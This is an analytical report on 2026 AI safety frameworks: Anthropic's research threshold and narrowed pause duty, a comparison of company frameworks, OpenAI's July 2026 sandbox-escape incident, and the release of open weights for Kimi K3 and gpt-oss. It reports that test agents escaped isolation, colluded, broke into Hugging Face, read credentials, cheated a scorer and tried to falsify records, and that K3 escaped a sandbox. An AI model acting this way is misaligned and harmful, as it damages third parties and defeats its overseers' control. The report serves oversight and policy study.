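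Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgement applying a threshold can involve. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". This requires AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase.

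Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the work does not necessarily bring twice the progress. Under version 3.4, the threshold is also not met if progress would have slowed sharply without AI and AI has only kept it steady.

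On 5 November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and other internal data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

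On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. In an earlier version it had written that it "may imminently meet" it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the determination on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November it had published the safety documentation for its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

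The episode gives reasons both to trust and to doubt self-assessment. Anthropic gave outsiders unusual access, let them publish a disagreement and then announced that it had met its own threshold, which a company determined to avoid extra duties would be unlikely to do. But METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 times is consistent with the threshold having been crossed or not. Anthropic also had the right to redact what METR published, and the public version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

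In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees who help choose the board) decide whether the redactions go that far. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review for any report.

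### How Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause

From September 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was based on one promise, which version 2.2 (2025) still described as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. If those measures were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, even if every competitor carried on.

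Version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve what had not. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Most of the demanding standards, such as a strong argument that no user could cause a catastrophe with a model or with stolen weights, are now industry recommendations.

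Anthropic still has a duty to delay development and release in two situations:

1. **Anthropic is ahead.** It has built, or is about to build, a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
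2. **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. It must then match their standard, and delay until it does.

Anthropic's policy requires no delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, or reveals too little for Anthropic to judge. That is arguably the most dangerous situation, and it resembles the actual state of the industry more than the two situations in which the policy does require delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and version 3.1, in April, made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

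Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has since described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

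The argument has merit, since a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives the public little protection. But under the old wording, an outsider could look at a model and its safeguards to assess whether Anthropic had broken its word. Now the outsider must also know what Anthropic believes about its competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic expects that it will often have too little information to tell whether one of the situations applies.

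OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. A single careless company could therefore release Anthropic from the second duty and give OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements, so both companies' promises are weaker as long as a serious competitor has no framework.

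The determination of November 2026 is the first real test of the new wording. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which is part of the condition for the first duty, but it would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. It was not obliged to stop, but it slowed down anyway. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports a six-week delay that Anthropic plans to keep until January and will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved dozens of employees to safety work and announced that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic still paused under the narrower duty, but it now chooses how long the pause lasts.

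Anthropic can change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect and record the differences in a log, so the public may learn of a change only once it applies. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the extra time had produced better tests and that the delay had posed minimal risk.

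Some edits do not lower the standard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of old goals, lists a goal to build an internal method for breaking the company's own weapons safeguards that works at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, reported success on 6 October 2026 and removed the goal from the Roadmap two weeks later.

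### How typical the three companies are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some of the most complete frameworks. METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements. These three companies, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 include all nine. Amazon includes eight, Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA include five each, and the Canadian company Cohere includes four.

All twelve companies provide for revising their frameworks, so Anthropic's ability to rewrite its promise is normal. Elements that apply before release are less common. Only seven frameworks include plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and without such plans a company could easily conclude that a dangerous model was below its threshold. Eleven promise to protect the weights from theft, but this element doesn't cover other ways of losing control of them, and METR's table has no entry for a company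 that gives its weights away.

The lists of risks vary even more. Eleven of the twelve include biological or chemical weapons, but only six include the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation. Cohere leaves out weapons of mass destruction and concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Some of these harms are closer to what Chinese officials test for than to any of Anthropic's four thresholds.

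METR compared the frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own, so it used version 2.2. Based on the promise in that version, METR counts Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Version 3.4 would probably still qualify because it contains conditions for delaying development, but those conditions now depend largely on what Anthropic's competitors do.

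## Internal use: the July 2026 OpenAI test incident

Developers promise less in their frameworks about models they keep inside the company than about models they sell, and Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes internal models completely. That is reasonable as long as a model can do little harm before outsiders can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, and a model that had never been on sale did most of the damage.

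### From the first warnings to the breach

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. To measure the most its models could do, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to the company's technical report of 26 August, two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy in a version with full safeguards. The other was a research prototype of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used the prototype, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. OpenAI (2026) called the prototype a "pre-release model" in its first announcement on 21 July and corrected this a week later.

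Agents had been getting around their restrictions since May, some of them in training and others in tests. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages | One team saw this, but the people who later led the incident response did not grasp its importance |
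| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the same service to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again by another route and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this |
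| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | It made its role public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert is the most telling because staff identified the test causing the trouble and let it continue.

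During the breach, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers. They gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and took some internal data. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored credentials. Agents running a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, regained access that day using material the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was unaffected.

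Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted the participants. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined. Agents joined even though they noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

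Many of these agents had tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, though in both they did it for the sake of a test result. OpenAI first wrote that they were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce correct answers by cheating, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, which they believed would check how they had obtained their answers. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

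### Why internal deployment is a separate problem

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". The prototype fits this definition because OpenAI's staff used it for research and nobody else could. GPT-5.6 Sol fits only in part, because the model was on sale but customers could not get the version with reduced safeguards.

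The Apollo report came out in April 2025, when there was little public evidence about internal use, and Stix and colleagues called parts of their account speculative. The July incident supports some of their concerns better than others.

**Fewer safeguards.** A company restricts what its public models will do, but its staff may use versions without those restrictions. Stix and colleagues expected pressure to weaken safeguards internally, because safeguards often make a model less capable. A company also invests in safety before a release partly to protect its reputation with customers, and that motive is weaker without customers. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that, with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level in the test setup. A test of maximum ability can't simply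 use the product's settings, though, so the test environment's isolation has to make up for the missing safeguards.

Stix and colleagues thought companies might give internal systems access to computing power, source code and even the mechanisms that train or oversee them. In the July test, OpenAI instead tried to isolate its agents. It gave them a shared login to the package service, which was enough for them to start leaving each other messages, but they got most of their access by breaking in. The incident is therefore poor evidence that companies grant too many permissions, though it is better evidence that capable agents can acquire permissions nobody gave them.

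The main risk described in the Apollo report is that companies will use AI systems to do AI research, and that a system secretly pursuing its own goals could then influence its successors without anyone noticing. The July agents were not doing AI research, and when they tried to falsify records of their actions, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. But the incident shows how a fault can spread from one model to another. OpenAI found that training had rewarded cheating and the probing of computer systems, and that this behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. On 25 July the company stopped training and running both the prototype and the models derived from it.

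The public usually learns what a model can do only when it is released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release, as Stix and colleagues point out, and a company may never release its most capable model. In July the public first heard of the breach from the victim, which did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

The later investigation gave outsiders only a limited view. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them but could remove any non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their own report gives a start date of 26 June, but they concentrated on those seven days. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in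 at OpenAI or the company's plans to prevent another breach. Most of what is known about the warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI.

METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

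### What OpenAI's framework required in July

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in force in July 2026, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents "deployed only internally" if they are significant and represent a substantial increase in capability. OpenAI's correction of 28 July therefore mattered, because the framework would certainly have covered a "pre-release" model but covered a prototype for internal use only if it was a large enough advance. OpenAI had described the prototype as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying by how much. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

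If the framework covered the prototype, OpenAI's duties depended on its capability level. A model is at High for cybersecurity if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. After the breach it would be hard to argue that the prototype was below that level. For such a model OpenAI promises:

- security controls that meet its High standard
- safeguards against misuse before external release, which did not matter for a model nobody outside could use
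- safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment"

The promise about misalignment comes closest to what went wrong in July, and it is more specific than the framework's wording on internal use. But OpenAI could argue that a prototype used by a few employees was not deployed on a large scale, and a critic could answer that the company was running tens of thousands of agents at once. It is also unclear whether a test counts as deployment.

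At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way a model reaches Critical is by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The July agents used previously unknown security flaws, no human directed them, and OpenAI wrote that they had attacked "hardened production environments". But OpenAI designated its first Critical model, Astra, only on 1 September, so it had not applied this duty to the prototype.

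One reason may be that the threshold describes what a single model can do. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A company could therefore test one agent at a time, correctly rate the model below Critical, and still be unprepared for what hundreds of copies do together.

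The framework's chapter on measuring capabilities also has no rule on how to contain a model during a test. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to show what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI was following this approach when it ran ExploitGym without the usual filters. The company already knew of the danger, as the framework's description of the risks at High shows. It includes models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring and so compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

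The harm from the breach was also far below the level the framework is meant to prevent, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI's other document, the Frontier Governance Framework, fits the incident better in one respect. It covers models in external use and "in some cases" those in internal use, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Its definition of losing control includes a model that evades its developer's controls, as the July agents did. But it too is about severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It mainly describes how OpenAI investigates smaller incidents and checks whether it has to report them under laws such as California's SB 53.

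It is hard to identify a promise that OpenAI clearly broke in July. The best candidate is the duty on security controls, since agents took administrator control of systems in the research environment. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to review the incident under the Preparedness Framework with the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees it.

### The pause and the new safeguards

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume one workload at a time. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family and locked up the weights, but on 29 July it shut down one more version it had since identified.

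OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. Axios reports that the company presented these steps as part of a wider tightening of standards, not only as a response to the breach. The other cause was Astra, which might have reached the Critical level. The framework did not clearly oblige OpenAI to pause because of what the prototype had done.

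Besides the 30-minute rule for pausing flagged activity, OpenAI announced several changes that apply to internal models:

- Risky code has to run inside isolated virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control.
- OpenAI will test models for misaligned behaviour throughout their life, including models that it uses only internally.
- A new procedure will set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a security boundary or unauthorised cooperation between agents. It will also settle who can pause or end the work.
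- Staff will get tools to stop every test of a given type at once.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning, but the outside investigators did not check the claim. For its review of the incident, OpenAI had also improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. A new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

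On 27 June the alert worked but staff decided not to stop the test, so better detection would not have been enough. The 30-minute rule is more useful because staff now need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop.

### The same event in a Chinese laboratory

OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If the Shanghai company ran the same test on an unreleased prototype and its agents broke into another firm's servers, the Interim Measures would not apply to the test. That would be true even if the company also ran a public chatbot on an older model.

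China's general laws would cover parts of the event. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, applies to network operators, including anyone who owns or manages a network, so it would very probably cover a laboratory with its own computing cluster. Operators must protect their networks against intrusion, keep logs for at least six months and prepare emergency plans. These duties apply before any harm occurs, and the logs would help investigators afterwards. But the duties are mainly meant to keep attackers out, and they don't require a laboratory to check whether its own model could get out and attack someone else. An amendment in force since January 2026 commits the state to closer monitoring of AI risks but does not require laboratories to test their models.

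The national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators to report sufficiently serious ones within hours. The firm whose servers the agents attacked might have to report, and so might the Shanghai company if the agents had seriously damaged its own systems, as could happen in a case like OpenAI's. But an odd message board inside a test, such as the one OpenAI's staff found on 27 June, would probably not be serious enough, so the authorities would learn of the problem only after the damage was done.

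The Cybersecurity Law also forbids breaking into other people's networks, and Article 285 of the Criminal Law punishes breaking into computer systems or unlawfully taking data from them. The offence requires intent. Employees who started a test in good faith did not intend a break-in, and a model cannot be a defendant. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a manager who knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. The hacked firm could also sue for damages. Liability gives the laboratory a reason to be careful, but no official would look at the test beforehand.

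Chinese officials are aware of the danger. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, said on 1 September that particular vigilance was needed against frontier models bypassing sandboxes, getting around safety boundaries and attacking real systems outside, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. That closely matches the July incident. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more concerned with foreign models, writing that advanced American ones, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

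In May, the regulator and two other government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The policy is more relevant to the July incident than anything in the Interim Measures, because it concerns the developer and how its agents behave. It is unclear whether officials would apply it to a laboratory that uses its agents only internally.

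### Can a company contain its own models?

The case for leaving internal use alone is that a company can control it. The models run on the company's own computers, few people use them, and staff can switch them off. Companies also need to test dangerous abilities before release, and might run fewer tests if rules made them slow or expensive. The damage in July was limited, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented most of it. Reuters describes similar confidence among Chinese policymakers, who generally treat AI's risks as containable through technical standards, regulation and state oversight.

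The events of 2026 show that a company can fail to contain its models for weeks. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, took over an internal service in June and got out again on 8 July, one day after tests resumed on the rebuilt system. The problem is not confined to OpenAI, since Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got past a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute in August. These events do not show that containment is impossible, because OpenAI had left gaps it could have closed, such as the shared login and the research runs that nobody monitored.

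OpenAI also did not switch its agents off in time. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Wijk and colleagues add that the attack had already weakened considerably by the morning of 12 July, because many agent runs had ended and the agents were finding little of use. OpenAI's alert came a week later.

The argument for containment also depends on the assumption that a company will bear the consequences of its own failures. In July, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Neither OpenAI's framework nor China's Interim Measures would have protected such a firm in advance. China is now drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. If it covers agents that companies use only internally, it could require a laboratory to secure its sandbox before a test begins. A standard limited to agents offered to users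 would leave the same gap as Article 2.

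## Published weights: Kimi K3 and gpt-oss

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the control it would need to contain the model. Two releases show how differently developers prepare for this. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss, after its researchers tested how dangerous they could make the larger one. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 with a long list of capability scores, but its model card reports no comparable test.

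| | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 27 July 2026 | 5 August 2025 |
| Size | 2.8 trillion parameters | 117 billion and 21 billion parameters |
| Licence | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large commercial users | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Developer's tests for severe misuse | None in the model card | Original models and a maliciously retrained version |
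| Safety framework | None found | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 |

A rule with SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered neither Kimi K3 nor gpt-oss. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the total was at most about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirteenth of the threshold. For K3, ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates that no Chinese model released by October 2026 had crossed 10^26 FLOP. It adds that training compute understates the power of models like K3, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time.

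### What Moonshot published

Moonshot released K3 on its own servers on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported that they arrived that day as a 1.56-terabyte download. Seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Few people own a computer that could run a model this large, whereas the smaller gpt-oss model fits on a good laptop. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore rent it from someone who has downloaded it.

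Kimi K3's licence lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the model free of charge, provided they keep the copyright notice and obey the law. Moonshot AI added two commercial conditions. A company whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months must reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model as a service. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The licence has no list of forbidden uses and no clause that would let Moonshot withdraw the model or make users install a corrected version.

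The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives results on 45 benchmarks of reasoning, coding, office work and vision. None tests whether K3 would help with weapons or resist misuse. The closest information is in a footnote on one of Moonshot's own coding benchmarks, which includes cybersecurity and safety-related tasks. It lists how often rival models refused a task or passed it to a fallback model. Claude Fable 5 did so on 14 of 80 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. Moonshot gives no such figure for K3. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the company has acknowledged one weakness: when a request is ambiguous, K3 can be too proactive and make decisions the user didn't expect.

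There is no sign that Moonshot had a safety framework when it made this decision. The company is not on METR's list of those that have published one, and it was not among the nine developers the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026. The AI Agent Index's entry for *Kimi OK Computer*, an earlier Moonshot agent, lists "None found" for a safety framework, internal safety evaluations and third-party testing. That entry describes a product from September 2025, and Moonshot may have done more since then. But a private procedure would not have let outsiders check whether K3 should have been released.

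Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), filled part of the gap with their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before the weights came out. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of writing working attacks on a web browser's software. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), had been the most capable open-weight model in this field and scored 24%. K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

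The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, which matters more for a model about to leave its developer's control. The American firm Frontier Security reported K3's escape in August from a sandbox the UK institute had developed, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

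Some of K3's protection runs only on Moonshot's servers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a report from a little-known auditor called Anzen Research, compared the version that Moonshot hosts with a copy of the published weights at another host. Only Moonshot's version had a filter. The copy also ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so differences in behaviour between the two can't be attributed to the filter alone. Anyone who runs the published weights must add their own filter or go without one.

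### Which Chinese duties attached to K3

People can access K3 through Moonshot's own chatbot, the published weights, another company's service, or a copy that somebody runs privately or abroad. The Interim Measures apply differently to each.

Moonshot offers its Kimi chatbot to the mainland public, so it has all the duties of a provider, including the filing. Switching the chatbot to K3 was presumably a big enough change to require a new assessment. Because the filing tests use raw answers, they would have covered much the same weights that Moonshot was about to publish. But they would not have covered K3's willingness to attack computer systems, which the British and American testers noticed.

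Publishing the weights was a separate act, and on a plain reading of Article 2 it created no duty. The model card links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, so mainland users probably didn't need a foreign website to get K3. In 2023, according to The Standard, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished the Interim Measures, but K3's weights came out eleven days after its launch.

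A company that builds a service for the mainland public on K3 has its own duties, which depend on where the model runs. If its app calls a filed model through Moonshot's API, its position is the same as that of the retailer in the Shanghai example. If it downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, its position is less certain even when Moonshot has a filing, because officials examined Moonshot's service, not the company's.

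If the downstream company has to file, it must check a sample of the model's training data. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers usually don't release their training data when they publish weights, so the company could sample only the data it had added. It could still test the model's answers, so officials would learn what the model produces but not what the original developer trained it on.

When a company in China runs K3 only for its own staff, Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes that use, and no one has to tell the regulator about the copy. The same applies to a hobbyist who rents a server and uses the model alone. China's general laws against hacking still apply to both. Outside China, local law applies. Any of the seven hosts on OpenRouter that served only foreign customers had no duty under the Interim Measures to filter K3's answers or test it. If such a host reached mainland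 users and broke Chinese rules, the regulator could have its service blocked.

### Is publishing weights a "service"?

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, write that the Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models. This is plainly right in the sense that a public chatbot has the same duties whether or not its developer has published the weights. Claiming that publishing weights is itself a service would go much further, and Özcan and colleagues do not discuss which article would make it one. They mainly criticise the rules for concentrating on matters such as content and user rights and giving less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

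There is a case that the rules cover publishing weights. Han Kun lawyers read them as already covering companies that sell API access and never show consumers a finished app. Publishing weights gives the public even more, since a person with the file can generate anything the model can produce. It would also be odd if Moonshot had to keep prohibited content out of its chatbot but could give the same people a copy without the filter. Moonshot can't claim the exclusion in Article 2's third paragraph, which covers only organisations that have not served the mainland public.

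The last argument proves less than it seems to, because losing the exclusion does not turn everything a company does into a service. The first paragraph still applies only when somebody uses generative AI to provide a service that generates content. A person who downloads K3 generates the content on their own machine, whereas with an API the provider's computers generate it.

The duties are better evidence for the narrow reading. A provider has to stop illegal output when it finds it, correct the model, protect what users type in and handle their complaints. Moonshot can do all of this for its chatbot but none of it for a copy on someone else's server. The drafters also dropped wording that, in PwC's account, would have covered those who serve the public indirectly. Officials have not treated K3's publication as a problem under these rules. Two days after the launch, Beijing's city government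 publicised the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). A city's publicity is weak evidence about the law, and the cyberspace regulator could take another view.

For Moonshot the answer makes little difference, because its chatbot already brings K3 under the filing tests. It would matter more to a university or start-up that publishes weights and runs no public service. The wide reading would require that developer to meet the tests on content before publishing, while the narrow reading would let it publish without permission. That could change if the government adopts its October 2026 proposal to license exports of some AI models, because the proposal may treat publication as an export.

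### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had last published the weights of a language model in 2019, with GPT-2. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss to allow more safety tests, pointing out that the company could not take the weights back once it had published them.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the decision to publish gpt-oss depended on the model's capability level. OpenAI's safeguards for hosted models, such as filters and account closures, don't work on a downloaded copy, so a High rating would have made publication very hard to justify. The original gpt-oss models were below High in all three tracked categories, but others could retrain them, so OpenAI retrained the larger one itself, using a method it called malicious fine-tuning.

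The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until its refusal rate was close to 0%. They then tried to raise its ability in biology by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that a player solves by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. They did not try to raise its ability in the third category, AI self-improvement, in the same way.

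In both fields the retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. OpenAI also investigated whether publishing gpt-oss would advance open models' abilities in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any special training of its own, though OpenAI accepted that gpt-oss might bring a marginal increase. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High, and OpenAI went ahead with publication.

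This was a serious test, and the framework influenced the decision. But the test could not establish the "worst case", because OpenAI tried only some of the ways people could alter the model. Its highest score is therefore a lower limit on what a determined attacker could reach, and the true maximum may be higher. In 2025 the gap was probably small, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training software and specialists. However, the number of ways to alter the model grows as training methods improve, and the published file stays available.

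### What has happened to that evidence since

The conclusion about gpt-oss itself has probably held up, because other open models soon became more useful to an attacker. The UK institute found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports these results in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The institute had not yet been able to test K3's weights.

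OpenAI's comparison with existing open models has proved less useful for deciding on releases, because the baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. K3 would have failed the comparison on cybersecurity because it beat the most capable open-weight model of the month before. The next developer can compare its model with K3 and find that it adds little. Each release in a series could look harmless by this measure, yet together they could greatly increase the capabilities anyone can download.

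When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This is a looser test than OpenAI's, because that frontier presumably includes closed models. K3 would pass it easily, since it is well behind the best American models. Moonshot also states this only as an aim, and sets no threshold or consequence for missing it.

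Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning environments. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still beat its predecessor, and no outsider has verified the figures. Others could try to train the missing skills back in, but unlike a filter on a server, this protection remains when someone copies the weights. OpenAI had likewise filtered some hazardous material on chemical and biological weapons out of the training data for gpt-oss.

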